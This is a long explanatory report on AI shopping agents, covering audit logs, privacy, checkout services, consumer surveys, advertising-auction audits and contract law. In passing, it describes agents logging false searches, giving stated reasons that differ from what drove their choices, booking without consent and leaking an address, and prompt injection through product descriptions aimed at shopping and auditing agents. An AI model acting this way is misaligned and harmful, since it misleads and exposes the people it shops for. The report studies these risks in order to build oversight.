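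Srivastava's prototype does this quickly, processing 50,000 events in 47 milliseconds and checking a single event in less than 0.013 milliseconds. A participant needs only 16 other hashes to prove that an event belongs to a batch of that size, because 16 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 65,536 events. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 512 bytes.

The speed tests don't show that companies would submit their events, or that the events would be accurate. If the runner's agent looked at one shop but logged six, the timeline would keep the false entry, just as x402's ledger keeps fake sales.

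The order of events also depends partly on the participants' clocks. Srivastava says it doesn't, but that is true only of events in different batches. Within a batch, his software sorts a transaction's events by the times the participants reported. An agent can finish a purchase in two seconds, well inside one batch, so an auditor would have to trust those times to find out whether a cheaper offer arrived before or after the agent paid.

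### An agent's stated reasons

An agent's stated reasons for a choice may not describe what led to it. A field for those reasons would be easy to add to any of these records, and the runner could then read, "I chose this pair for its cushioning and its 4.7-star rating." But a language model produces that sentence as it produces any other text. The models that nearly always booked the first hotel in Kireyev's audit could still have praised the hotel's location if asked. Replaying a transaction doesn't solve this either. Fan and colleagues note that their reconstruction doesn't recover the model's private reasoning.

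An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they often contain claims people can check. If the agent says the shoes have 4.7 stars and were the cheapest of six pairs, the log should contain the rating and all six prices. A false claim is a good reason to distrust the agent, whatever its motive.

Repeated runs can also test the reason an agent gives for its choice. If an auditor lowers the winning pair's rating and the agent still picks that pair every time, the rating probably wasn't decisive. To run this test, the auditor needs the agent's instructions, its model version and every offer it saw, in order. Keeping those records would be more useful than keeping a paragraph of explanation.

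### Privacy

A log with all that information would also be useful to sellers. In the simulated sales of cars and homes, sellers that learned a buyer's budget quoted prices close to it. A record of the runner's rejected offers would show which colours she dislikes, which brands she will pay extra for and how long she hesitates.

AP2 handles part of this with selective disclosure. If her open mandate lists two pairs of shoes and three merchants, the agent reveals only the pair and merchant chosen for the final checkout. The other entries appear as hashes, and the software can add decoy hashes so that the merchant can't tell how many alternatives she had.

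A hash alone wouldn't hide a price limit. A limit under $120 has only about 12,000 possible values in cents, so a laptop could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched. AP2 therefore requires a random value with each hidden entry, which makes guessing impractical. Srivastava's event format has no such requirement, so short, predictable entries could be guessed if their hashes reached the wrong people.

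An agent can hide some entries, but not the maximum price, because the wallet provider and the processor need it to check the payment. The merchant doesn't usually see it, but AP2 allows a merchant to process its own payments, and such a merchant could learn the limit. By then it would already have signed the checkout, so it couldn't raise the price of these shoes, but it could keep the figure and use it to price her next pair.

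Privacy and inspection conflict less if each party holds only the records it needs. The merchant needs proof that the runner authorised this pair, and the card network needs proof that she authorised the $119 payment. Only she, or someone checking for her, needs the list of rejected offers. The company behind the agent will probably hold that list anyway, which gives it a detailed profile of her. It could encrypt the full log with a key that she controls and delete the log after the period for returns and disputes. She would have to look after the key, and the company couldn't use the log to investigate complaints without asking her.

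### Who will read the log?

Most buyers probably won't read these records. AP2's documentation recommends notifying users and giving them a way to manage their active mandates, but it doesn't specify what a notification should contain. Nobody seems to have measured how often people open their shopping agents' logs, or what they notice if they do.

A short summary would help, as long as the agent doesn't write it. AP2 already requires ordinary code to show the buyer what she is about to authorise, and the same kind of code could produce a summary after the purchase. The runner's summary might read: "Bought one pair for $119. Your limit was $119.99. No delivery date guaranteed. Other approved pair: price not checked." The last line would have been more useful to her than all the signatures. Each line should link to the record behind it, so that she can check anything that looks odd.

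She could also check a few purchases at random. Suppose her agent makes 200 purchases a year and she properly examines ten. If 20 of the 200 have a fault, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only four do, her chance is about 19%. Sampling works better for a consumer organisation, which could draw purchases from many customers of the same service. With a fault rate of 2%, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty purchase. Somebody other than the agent or its provider has to pick the sample, and it also makes sense to check every expensive purchase.

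A separate auditing agent could read every log in full. Mao and colleagues describe an agent of this kind on Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents. The payment and the finished work stay in escrow while an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms and the seller gets paid. The researchers warn that the evaluator is a new target for attack, since anyone who compromises it can get bad work approved.

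An auditor for the runner's purchases would face the same danger, because a merchant could hide instructions in a product description and the auditor would read them in the log, just as her shopping agent did on the page. The auditor should use a different model from the shopping agent, to avoid sharing its mistakes. The auditor's supplier should earn nothing from the merchants or from the shopping agent's provider. The auditor would also need to see her private limits, so she would have to trust it with information that AP2 hides from sellers.

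Ordinary code can do much of this work without a language model. It can check whether $119 is below the limit, whether the product number is on the list and whether the hashes match. Fan and colleagues score all their tasks with rules like these. The auditing agent could then concentrate on questions that take judgement, such as whether a walking shoe counts as a running shoe.

Before relying on an auditor, a consumer organisation could test it on a few hundred logs, some with planted faults, and publish how many faults it found and how often it raised a false alarm. BazaarBench's AI judge did well when people rechecked its verdicts, but it was looking for known kinds of failure. An auditor of shopping logs would also have to notice products missing from the log, such as the $89 pair that the agent never looked for, which would require searching the shops itself.

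## Checkout by AI assistants in 2025 and 2026: how far shoppers trust it

AP2's sample agents use pretend payment providers, but shoppers have been able to buy real goods through AI assistants since September 2025. Most of these services ask the shopper to approve each purchase, so she mainly has to trust the assistant's choice of product and shop.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. A shopper asks for, say, gifts for a ceramics lover, and ChatGPT shows her some products. If one supports Instant Checkout, she can tap "Buy", confirm the order, delivery and payment details, and pay without leaving the chat. The merchant accepts or declines the order, takes the payment and handles delivery and returns. At launch, shoppers could buy one item at a time from American sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI promised that over a million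 Shopify merchants would follow.

Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence its product results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and quality. Both can be true if OpenAI's statement was only about which products appear, not how the merchants selling them are ranked. A merchant that paid the fee could still have an edge over one that didn't, and a shopper who confirmed every step wouldn't have seen it.

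The service lasted just over five months. According to Forrester, OpenAI closed it in March 2026, and use had been low and flat throughout. Walmart said its conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) was three times lower for products sold inside the chat than for those that sent shoppers to its website. The two groups contained different products, which may explain part of the gap.

Instant Checkout never required people to give up much control, so distrust may not be the explanation. Single-item orders suit people buying a vase better than people buying a week's groceries, and many conversations may never have reached a "Buy" button. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes shopping agents. She said that ChatGPT recommends specific products only 9% of the time when people ask about a type of product,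 such as ski gloves. Her company sells a competing service, but if she is even roughly right, most shoppers had no purchase to confirm.

Chinese shoppers also seem to have been more willing. Forrester reports that Alipay, a payment service linked to the online retailer Alibaba, announced in February 2026 that its AI payments had passed 120 million transactions. Most came from Alibaba's assistant Qwen, which people mainly used to buy food and drink. People who reorder a regular meal lose little if the assistant chooses badly, and they notice the mistake at once.

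### The 2026 holiday season

After closing Instant Checkout, OpenAI turned to merchants' apps inside ChatGPT, most of which sent customers to the merchant's website to pay. Google kept checkout in the chat, announcing in January 2026 that people would be able to pay selected American merchants from Gemini, its assistant, or from AI Mode in its search engine. Digiday reports that Google began extending this to Canada in November.

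Retailers set their own conditions for AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini. Outside agents can buy directly from QVC. Tapestry offers its products in Google's AI tools, but agents can't check out on its own site.

On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). In November it returned to payments by giving these agents ChatGPT Wallet. The user adds a card once and approves each purchase with her face or fingerprint (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees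 the real number. The substitute works in a shop's existing checkout, so the agent can try to buy from a shop that has never dealt with OpenAI, although some websites may block it.

Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, much like AP2's closed mandates. If the shop charged for something else, this record would help her. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that approving a payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has received an order, so she also needs the retailer's confirmation.

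OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category and period. Walmart announced a version of this first. Tabassum and Brown reported on 21 October, in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, that from November customers would be able to give each agent its own profile in their Walmart account. They can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit. *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, gives example limits of $50, $100 and $200, and says Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

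Walmart lists each agent's purchases separately from the customer's own, which would help a household with several agents tell who placed an order. Customers can remove an agent at any time. They also need to know whether the spending limit applies to each order or to a whole month, because a $100 limit per order would let an agent spend $1,000 in ten orders.

### Amazon keeps Meta's agent out

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. It can fill in forms, send emails and shop with a single-use card number. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Muse asks the user before doing anything sensitive, and a second agent has to approve whatever it sends online. By mid-November it had more than 10 million users.

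Amazon has blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site. Bishop (2026) broke the news on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and may see and keep customers' private information. Meta replies that Muse can use a stored password or card without seeing it.

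Amazon's complaint about identification is reasonable, and Meta could easily address it. Amazon says that its own agent, which buys from other shops, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But Amazon also has money at stake, because it would earn less from advertising if fewer people looked at its pages. Digiday cites an estimate that it earned $20 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. Similar disputes have already reached the courts.

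The block also makes an agent's advice harder to judge. If Muse tells a parent that $210 is the lowest price it found for a stroller, that may be true only because Muse couldn't search Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website, so leaving it out would matter to many people. An agent could fix that part of the problem by listing the shops it couldn't search.

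### Why the surveys disagree

In surveys from 2026, the share of people who would let an agent buy for them ranges from 6% to 31%. PYMNTS published the lowest figure in December, two months after its *Will Holiday Shopping Go Agentic?* gave 24%. The highest comes from an Okta survey reported by Digiday. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports Gartner's result, and The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* covers a survey by a marketing software company.

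| Survey | People | What they would let AI do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, December 2026 | Consumers | Make a purchase on its own | 6% |
| Zeta, 2026 | 2,000 US adults who use AI for shopping | Buy gifts within a budget, without a review of each one | 9% |
| Gartner, January 2026 | 322 US consumers | Make the purchase decision | At most 11%, depending on the product |
| PYMNTS, October 2026 | Consumers | Shop and buy for them | 24% |
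| Okta, 2026 | Consumers | Complete a purchase they haven't reviewed | 31% very or rather likely |

Survey estimates of how many people would let AI buy for them depend on the answers offered. In Zeta's survey, 9% would allow AI to buy gifts without review, 50% would allow it if they approved each purchase first, and 40% would rather buy the gifts themselves. A headline could accurately report the share who would let AI buy for them as 9% or 59%, depending on whether it counted people who want to approve each purchase.

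PYMNTS's two figures probably differ for a similar reason. People who would let an agent "shop and buy" for them may assume it will show them the basket first, while "on its own" suggests it won't. PYMNTS may also have questioned different groups. Some people may have changed their minds, but opinion rarely falls by three quarters in two months.

Okta's question did rule out a review, and 31% still said they were likely to allow such a purchase. But answering "rather likely" doesn't commit anyone to allowing it. As Digiday describes the question, it also didn't offer approval as an alternative, so people who would have picked Zeta's middle answer had to choose between likely and unlikely. Most people (67%) said they were unlikely to allow the purchase, including 41% who wouldn't allow it at all.

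Gartner asked who decides what to buy, not who pays. A shopper who always buys the same washing powder can let an agent reorder it without letting the agent decide anything. Far more people would let AI help them choose than would let it decide. 31% were willing to let it narrow down the options for household supplies, and 28% for personal electronics.

The results also depend on who answers, but experience with AI doesn't always go with more trust. Among early adopters in Okta's survey, 62% would let an agent buy without checking. Zeta surveyed only people who already shop with AI, yet its figure is among the lowest. Its respondents were thinking about presents, where a bad choice is embarrassing as well as expensive. Sampling error explains little of the difference between surveys. Gartner's sample is the smallest whose size is known, and if it was random, the margin of error on its 11%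 is only about 3 points either way.

Okta sells software that controls who can log in to what, and Gartner sells advice to marketers. PYMNTS's October report accompanied a summit at the New York technology hub of Mastercard, which runs its own payment service for agents. These interests may have shaped the questions, but they are less likely to explain the low figures, because such results are unwelcome to anyone selling autonomous shopping.

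Survey results differ even on whether people will use AI at all. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 72% of Americans in a Bank of America survey didn't plan to use it for holiday shopping. *Who picked this gift?* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs survey in which 58% said they would use tools such as Gemini or Perplexity, up from 51% a year earlier. "Using AI" is a vague phrase, since a shopper who reads an AI summary above her search results could honestly answer yes or no. In one of Gartner's surveys, 72% of consumers said that generative AI appears in their apps and on the internet whether they asked for it or not.

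The survey answers agree more when the question is specific. In Zeta's survey, 77% wouldn't give an agent their card details and address. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, 73% weren't ready to trust a personal agent with their credit card details, according to newmoney's *Salesforce* (2026), a Greek news report. ChatGPT Wallet addresses part of this worry because the agent never receives the card number. But users still have to save their card with an AI company, and in PYMNTS's October survey only 14% would let an AI app store it.

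### What shoppers have done with agents

In Salesforce's survey, 31% of respondents had tried a personal agent, mostly to compare prices and products or find gift ideas. Among agent users, 19% had used one at the payment stage, which is about 6% of all respondents if "agent users" means everyone who had tried one.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. 36% of agent users said they had set up a separate credit card just for the agent, nearly twice as many as had used the agent to pay. At least 17% would therefore have a card for an agent they had never used to pay. They may have been preparing for later, or they may have understood the questions loosely, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage. A separate card is still a sensible precaution, because the shopper can give it a low limit and cancel it without losing her main card, and its statement shows only what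 the agent bought.

DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Iowa Public Radio's *What to know before using AI agents for holiday shopping* (2026) mentions an agent that booked a hotel without its user's consent and another that sent a user's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. These anecdotes don't show how often such problems happen.

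Ordinary inaccuracy is much better documented. Gartner surveyed 846 Americans in November and December 2025. Of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check all the information it provided, and 62% said that information wasted their time. In Zeta's survey, 94% cross-checked AI's information at least sometimes, and nearly half always did.

Yet people who say they check everything also say they trust the advice. In Zeta's survey, 92% of respondents were confident in AI's recommendations, and 76% would trust one as much as a friend's. Shoppers also act on the advice. According to Adobe figures in Digiday's article, visitors who came to American shopping sites from AI tools in August 2025 were 9% less likely to buy than other visitors. In September 2026 they were 90% more likely to buy, presumably because many had already decided before they arrived.

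So shoppers let AI assistants draw up the shortlist but keep control of payment. This is understandable, since a stolen card number is easier to picture than a suitable product missing from the list. But payment is the best-documented part of a purchase, while the shortlist usually leaves no record of what the assistant rejected or never found. More than half of Zeta's respondents worried that AI might leave out options that suited them better. Cross-checking won't help them much with that, because it usually means looking up the products already on the list.

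### How much agents sell

The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from start to finish in 2026, according to Digiday. Amazon's online stores sell about that much worldwide in two days. eMarketer expects the total to reach $1.59 billion in 2027 and $1.76 billion in 2028, growth of about 11% a year, which is slow for such a new market.

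The article's 2030 figure of $2.17 trillion is almost certainly a misprint for $2.17 billion, which is what two more years of 11% growth would produce. Sales would have to grow more than a thousandfold in those two years to reach $2.17 trillion.

Some published figures are much larger because they count sales that AI influenced. Before Cyber Week, the sales period around Black Friday, Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, or 21% of the total. If a shopper asks an assistant about headphones and then buys a pair herself, the sale may count towards Salesforce's total but not eMarketer's.

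The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported on 3 December that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, though this doesn't mean that an agent bought anything for them. It also reported that sales at brands with their own AI shopping agents grew 69% faster than at traditional retailers. Those brands may have been growing faster anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

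### Better trust or just more of it

In Zeta's survey, 88% said they would trust an assistant more if it explained why it recommended some products and excluded others. This doesn't show that explanations would help them choose, because the question didn't specify whether the explanation was true, and an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. More encouragingly, 58% said they would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it, which is a good reason to trust it less.

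An experiment could tell the two effects apart. Suppose shoppers review 100 baskets from an agent, half of them sound and half with a planted fault, such as the wrong size or a needlessly expensive model. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the sound baskets and 60% of the faulty ones. If explanations raise those figures to 95% and 75%, people trust the agent more but are no better at telling when they should. If the figures become 85% and 30%, their trust is better calibrated. Testers could run the same comparison for approval screens, spending limits and refund promises.

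An approval screen should help shoppers catch faults that appear on it, such as the wrong size or a surprising total. A face scan confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the screen. In Pan and colleagues' simulated negotiations, consulting the user stopped helping once the user replied only with stock phrases. A shopper who approves every request without reading it is doing much the same thing.

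A spending limit, by contrast, makes it reasonable to use an agent before knowing whether it is any good. A Walmart customer could start at $50, review the agent's purchases after a month and then decide whether to raise the limit. She should raise it slowly, because an agent that gets one purchase in five wrong still has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. She would also need to compare a few prices herself, since a purchase can look fine and still cost too much, as the bicycle in Project Deal did. According to newmoney, most people in the Salesforce survey said they would stop using an assistant after two or three mistakes, but they can only count the mistakes they notice.

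Refunds are the least settled of these protections. ChatGPT Wallet's users keep their usual card rights in eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. A blazer that the agent chose badly isn't defective, and the user's approval of the purchase would count against her. Speakers at the June 2026 industry panel that Kahn reported on agreed that nobody had settled who pays when an agent buys something its user didn't want. One expected customers to complain to the shop whatever its terms and conditions said.

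Shoppers would have some reason to trust a company that promised to pay for its agent's mistakes, because a company with a poor agent could hardly afford to. On $100 purchases, full refunds would cost the company about $2 per purchase if the agent got one in fifty wrong, and $20 if it got one in five wrong. But the promise would cover only mistakes that customers could detect and prove, so the company could reduce its bill either by improving the agent or by not telling customers when the agent had passed over a cheaper product.

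## Automated advertising auctions: an older machine market put to audit

Shoppers have only just begun to let software spend their money, but advertisers have done it for about twenty years. Programs buy and sell the ad spaces on a web page while it loads, and nobody at the buying or selling company sees the individual sale. Auditors have twice tried to follow British advertisers' money through this market, and even large companies struggled to get records of their own purchases.

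### One ad, from page to payment

Suppose a supermarket wants to reach people who cook. A reader opens a recipe page with an empty ad space on a newspaper's website. The newspaper's software offers the space to a supply-side platform (SSP), a company that sells ad space for publishers. The SSP sends a bid request to several demand-side platforms (DSPs), which buy ad space for advertisers. Each DSP checks the space against its clients' instructions, such as a maximum price or a list of banned sites, and may reply with a bid. The winner's ad appears a fraction of a second after the reader opens the page.

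Several other companies also take a cut. ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out how much. ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) divides an average £1 of advertisers' spending like this:

| Who received it | What they do | Share of £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and runs the campaign | 7p |
| DSP | Chooses spaces and bids for them | 8p |
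| Ad servers, data and verification companies | Deliver the ad, supply facts about audiences, check for fraud | 10p |
| Unknown | Unknown | 15p |
| SSP | Sells the space | 8p |
| Exchange bidding service | Lets several exchanges compete for one space | 1p |
| Publisher | Runs the website | 51p |

### The first audit

Fifteen advertisers took part, including Tesco, Unilever and British Airways, as did 12 publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph. The advertisers paid a flat fee towards the work, which cost many times what they contributed.

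PwC examined ads from 1 January to 20 March 2020, but getting the records took more than a year. Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single set of data. The records used five date formats, including "11.01.20", which could mean January or November. One company recorded an amount as £0.01, while another gave dollars to nineteen decimal places.

The 15 advertisers placed 267 million ads with the 12 publishers, and PwC could trace 31 million of them, or 12%, from buyer to publisher. The World Federation of Advertisers, in *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency*, calls this a starker result than the missing 15%. Only 19% of the advertisers' ads went to these publishers, so PwC traced about 2% of all the ads the advertisers bought. Each advertiser's ads appeared on an average of 40,524 websites.

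The missing 15% is the gap between the winning bid the DSP recorded and the revenue the SSP recorded. It could include hidden fees, markups by resellers, currency conversion, or a DSP lowering its bid after winning. It could also come partly from PwC's estimates where data was missing, so it doesn't prove that anyone kept money they shouldn't have.

The claim that half the money reaches publishers also needs care, because PwC found 290 routes from an advertiser to a publisher and gave each the same weight in its average, whether it carried a thousand ads or a million. The 12 publishers' individual shares ranged from 49% to 67%, averaging about 58%, and only one was below 51%. The 15% figure for the unknown share has the same weakness. That share varied from nothing on some routes to 86% on another, so the share missing from the total budget could be quite different from 15%.

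### The second audit

PwC repeated the study for ISBA and the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). *ISBA’s second study of programmatic supply chain finds significant increases* (AOP, 2023) reports that the unknown share of spending fell from 15% to 3%. Leading publishers also appeared to be getting a larger share of the money, according to Birmingham's *‘Unknown delta’* (2023).

But PwC traced only 61 million of 1.3 billion ads, or about 5%. Birmingham's headline puts the untraced share at 96%. Although the number of traced ads had doubled, their share of the total had fallen by more than half. AOP still reports a significant increase in the match rate, which makes sense only if it calculated the rate from a smaller total, perhaps the ads for which both sides had supplied usable data.

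The 3% figure therefore applies to about one ad in twenty, and probably to the ones with the best records. Some of the improvement may also reflect a change in advertisers, since PepsiCo and Vodafone were in both audits but Diageo and Domino's were only in the second.

### What can claim the credit

Three things might have reduced the unknown share: public lists of sellers, shared data formats, and better rights to data.

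The ad industry introduced public lists of authorized sellers because a dishonest seller could offer space on a well-known newspaper's website and run the ad somewhere else. With ads.txt, a publisher posts a file on its own site naming the companies allowed to sell its space. With sellers.json, a supply-side platform (SSP) publishes a list of the sellers it represents. A related standard adds the name of each company that handled the sale to the bid request. A demand-side platform (DSP) can check these records before it bids.

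ads.txt can't claim much of the improvement. At least 12 of the 15 advertisers in the first audit were already using it, when 15% of the money was missing. sellers.json may have done more, because ISBA was still urging the industry to adopt it in 2020, and it could have removed some unauthorised resellers and their markups. But both lists name sellers without giving their fees. The supermarket could confirm that every company on the route was genuine and still not know that one of them had kept 15p.

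The shared formats and standard permission letter have a stronger claim. After the first audit, trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and publishers wrote the *Financial Audit Toolkit*, available from AOP. It contains a list of the data each company should supply, a letter authorising the company to release that data, and principles for using it. These address the problems that delayed PwC in the first audit, and the trade bodies ran the second audit to test them.

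Nobody can tell how much of the 12-percentage-point fall each change caused, because PwC didn't audit the same ads with and without the toolkit. Part of the fall may also come from better record-keeping. If missing data created some of the 15%, better data would shrink that figure even if every company kept as much money as before and advertisers saved nothing.

The right to see data matters only if someone uses it. In the first audit, SSPs charged an average of about 14% of publishers' revenue, while their contracts set an average of about 12%. ISBA notes that later reconciliation might correct such differences, but a publisher has to compare its contract with the records to find them. Publishers rarely used their right to audit their SSPs, and some publisher staff didn't fully understand the contracts.

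An advertiser may have no such right if its agency signed the contract with the DSP. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the American advertisers' trade body, ran into this kind of obstacle in its own audit. The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) reports that 67 companies wanted to take part, 44 completed the legal work and 21 got their data. Three large DSPs, The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, did not participate. When companies handed over their records, more than 99% of the ads matched. That result isn't directly comparable with PwC's 12%, but it suggests that matching depends mostly on access and preparation.

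### The American figures for 2026

The ANA now publishes an audit every quarter, and access to data has improved. In the first quarter of 2026, 86 advertisers asked their suppliers for data and 66 got it with permission to use it in the study, according to the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* reports the third-quarter audit, which covers 102 advertisers who paid $175.5 million for 23.1 billion ads, or about three-quarters of a cent each.

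| Where the money went, third quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Ads that met the quality standard | 43.1% |
| DSP and SSP costs | 28.5% |
| Ads nobody could measure | 19.1% |
| Ads that people had no proper chance to see | 8.9% |
| Sites that exist mainly to carry ads | 0.4% |
| Detected fraud | 0.1% |

The ANA's 43.1% can't be compared with the 51% in Britain. The ANA leaves out agency and ad-serving fees, and it subtracts money spent on poor ads even when a publisher received it. It also matches DSPs' records with verification companies' records, not with publishers' receipts. It counts whatever remains after the known fees as the seller's revenue, so the method wouldn't reveal a gap like ISBA's missing 15%.

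Publishing the fees hasn't brought them down. DSP and SSP costs rose from 23.7% of spending at the end of 2025 to 28.5% in the third quarter of 2026, although the group of advertisers also grew and may have included more that used expensive suppliers.

The audits are less reliable as a guide to what advertisers should do. In the first quarter, the more efficient half of the advertisers bought from about 33,000 websites and apps and the other half from 67,000. The ANA recommended concentrating on fewer sites and suggested that the difference was structural. By the third quarter the pattern had reversed, and the more efficient half bought from 63,420 while the other half bought from 37,653. The more efficient half had also gone from paying less per ad to paying more. The ANA sorts advertisers by their results and then looks for differences between the groups, which can't show what caused the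 results.

### How far the comparison with shopping holds

An advertiser that spends millions can hire auditors and threaten to take its business elsewhere. A shopper whose agent buys one dehumidifier can do neither. Investigators for the ANA found that even many professional buyers didn't know what the detailed logs were, and only 41% of the advertisers the ANA surveyed said they used them. A consumer organisation that audited purchases for shoppers would need the companies involved to keep records in a common format from the start.

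Ads are also easier to compare than most purchases. The industry has agreed that an ad counts as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second, or two seconds for video. A program can apply this test billions of times. No such rule could establish whether a dehumidifier suits a particular basement or a caterer has understood the guests' diets.

Ads vary more than that rule suggests. TAG (2026), an industry group that fights advertising fraud, examined sites full of worthless, mass-produced AI text. On these sites, 77.2% of ads were viewable and 0.05% of traffic was fake, compared with 74.9% and 0.32% on ordinary sites. Advertisers also paid more per thousand ads that met the standard, $7.08 against $6.15. The supermarket's records could match perfectly and its ad could pass every automatic test, even if the ad appeared on a page that nobody had any reason to read. Ratings and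 badges could mislead a shopping agent in the same way.

The third difference, that advertising software follows fixed rules while a shopping agent interprets a request, is becoming less important. In a Comscore (2026) survey of over 200 media buyers, 77% expected to rely on AI to automate bids and pace their spending. And the British audits didn't depend on how the software chose its bids. They traced the money after a bid had won and didn't assess whether the supermarket should have bought a different space. The same method could trace a shopper's $184 through her agent, a marketplace and a shop, whatever kind of model made the choice, but it wouldn't show whether the choice was good.

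Advertising's experience with matching records applies directly to agents. If the agent's provider, the shop and the payment company each keep a perfect log under their own order numbers, an auditor may be unable to match the records. The purchase has to carry a shared reference from the moment it is made. AP2's signed mandates already link an order to its payment, but they don't record the commission that a marketplace or an agent's provider takes. To make those commissions traceable, every company would have to report its cut under the same reference.

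The shopper also needs a right to those records before anything goes wrong, because a company has little reason to grant it during a dispute. Advertisers can negotiate for that right, although 46 of the 67 in the ANA's first study still didn't get the data. A shopper usually accepts the terms her agent's provider has written. An "authorised seller" seal is easier for a company to offer than access to its fees but, judging by the British figures, is worth much less.

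Video advertisers have bought ads through software for years, and some already want oversight of AI agents. In *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a survey by the advertising trade body IAB, 36% wanted an audit trail of what an agent did and 40% wanted people to stay involved.

An audit of shopping agents should also state how many purchases it couldn't trace, as prominently as its findings. x402's records were complete but contained many circular payments, whereas advertising's records usually couldn't be matched with each other. Suppose a consumer organisation samples 100 purchases, can trace 12, and finds no hidden charges in those 12. It shouldn't report that hidden charges are rare, because the companies that take them may be the ones whose records were too poor to match.

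## Consumer law when the shopper is software

Unlike an advertiser, which can negotiate access to its suppliers' records, a shopper has to rely on the law. Much of consumer law requires sellers to give her information before she agrees to buy, but her agent can agree in a second or two, before she has read any of it. Some of the rules that apply to such a purchase date from the 1990s.

### Contracts that nobody read

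In most of the United States, an offer can become binding without any person seeing it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, applies in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, whose standard text appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts formed by software, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the person concerned.

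UETA's drafters thought of a program that places orders as a tool. If a company's computer orders paper whenever stock runs low, the order is the company's, because the company showed its intention to buy by setting the computer up. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, but they foresaw that some would learn from experience and left it to the courts to adapt the law. A court might hesitate to treat a language model that misreads "running shoes" as the same kind of tool. But if courts didn't treat it as one, sellers could hardly rely on any order from an agent.

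Under Section 8 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a seller whose system prevents a buyer from saving or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against the buyer, even if the seller's terms and conditions say otherwise. This gives sellers a reason to let buyers' agents keep copies. But the section doesn't require the company that provides the agent to save the copy or show it to the buyer.

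### Whose mistake was it?

Suppose the runner who got the wrong shoes had ordered them herself from a shop's automated system and typed 11 pairs instead of 1. Section 10 of UETA, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, would let her undo the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She would have to tell the shop promptly and return the shoes unused.

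The rule doesn't help her if her agent sends the 11, because the drafters deliberately limited it to human error. It probably doesn't help if she types 11 into her own agent either, because it applies to a person dealing with somebody else's program. She could argue that the agent belongs to the company that supplies it, but that fits badly with treating its orders as hers. The rule also doesn't help if the shop's system let her check the basket and correct the error before paying.

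The rule doesn't help with most of what agents buy through x402, whoever made the mistake, because most of it is information. A buyer can't give back information after reading it, and the drafters counted access to information as a benefit that prevents a buyer from undoing the deal.

Another part of section 10 could help when both sides are programs. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, a party that follows it can escape the effect of an error that the other party missed by not following it. The drafters meant this to cover machine errors too. AP2's checks might count as such a procedure. If the runner's agent ordered a pair that wasn't on her signed list and the merchant skipped its check, she would have an argument for cancelling. The merchant could reply that section 10 covers errors in transmission, and that this order arrived exactly as her agent sent it.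 She would not have this argument if the agent had put a walking shoe on the list, because the shoe would have passed the merchant's check.

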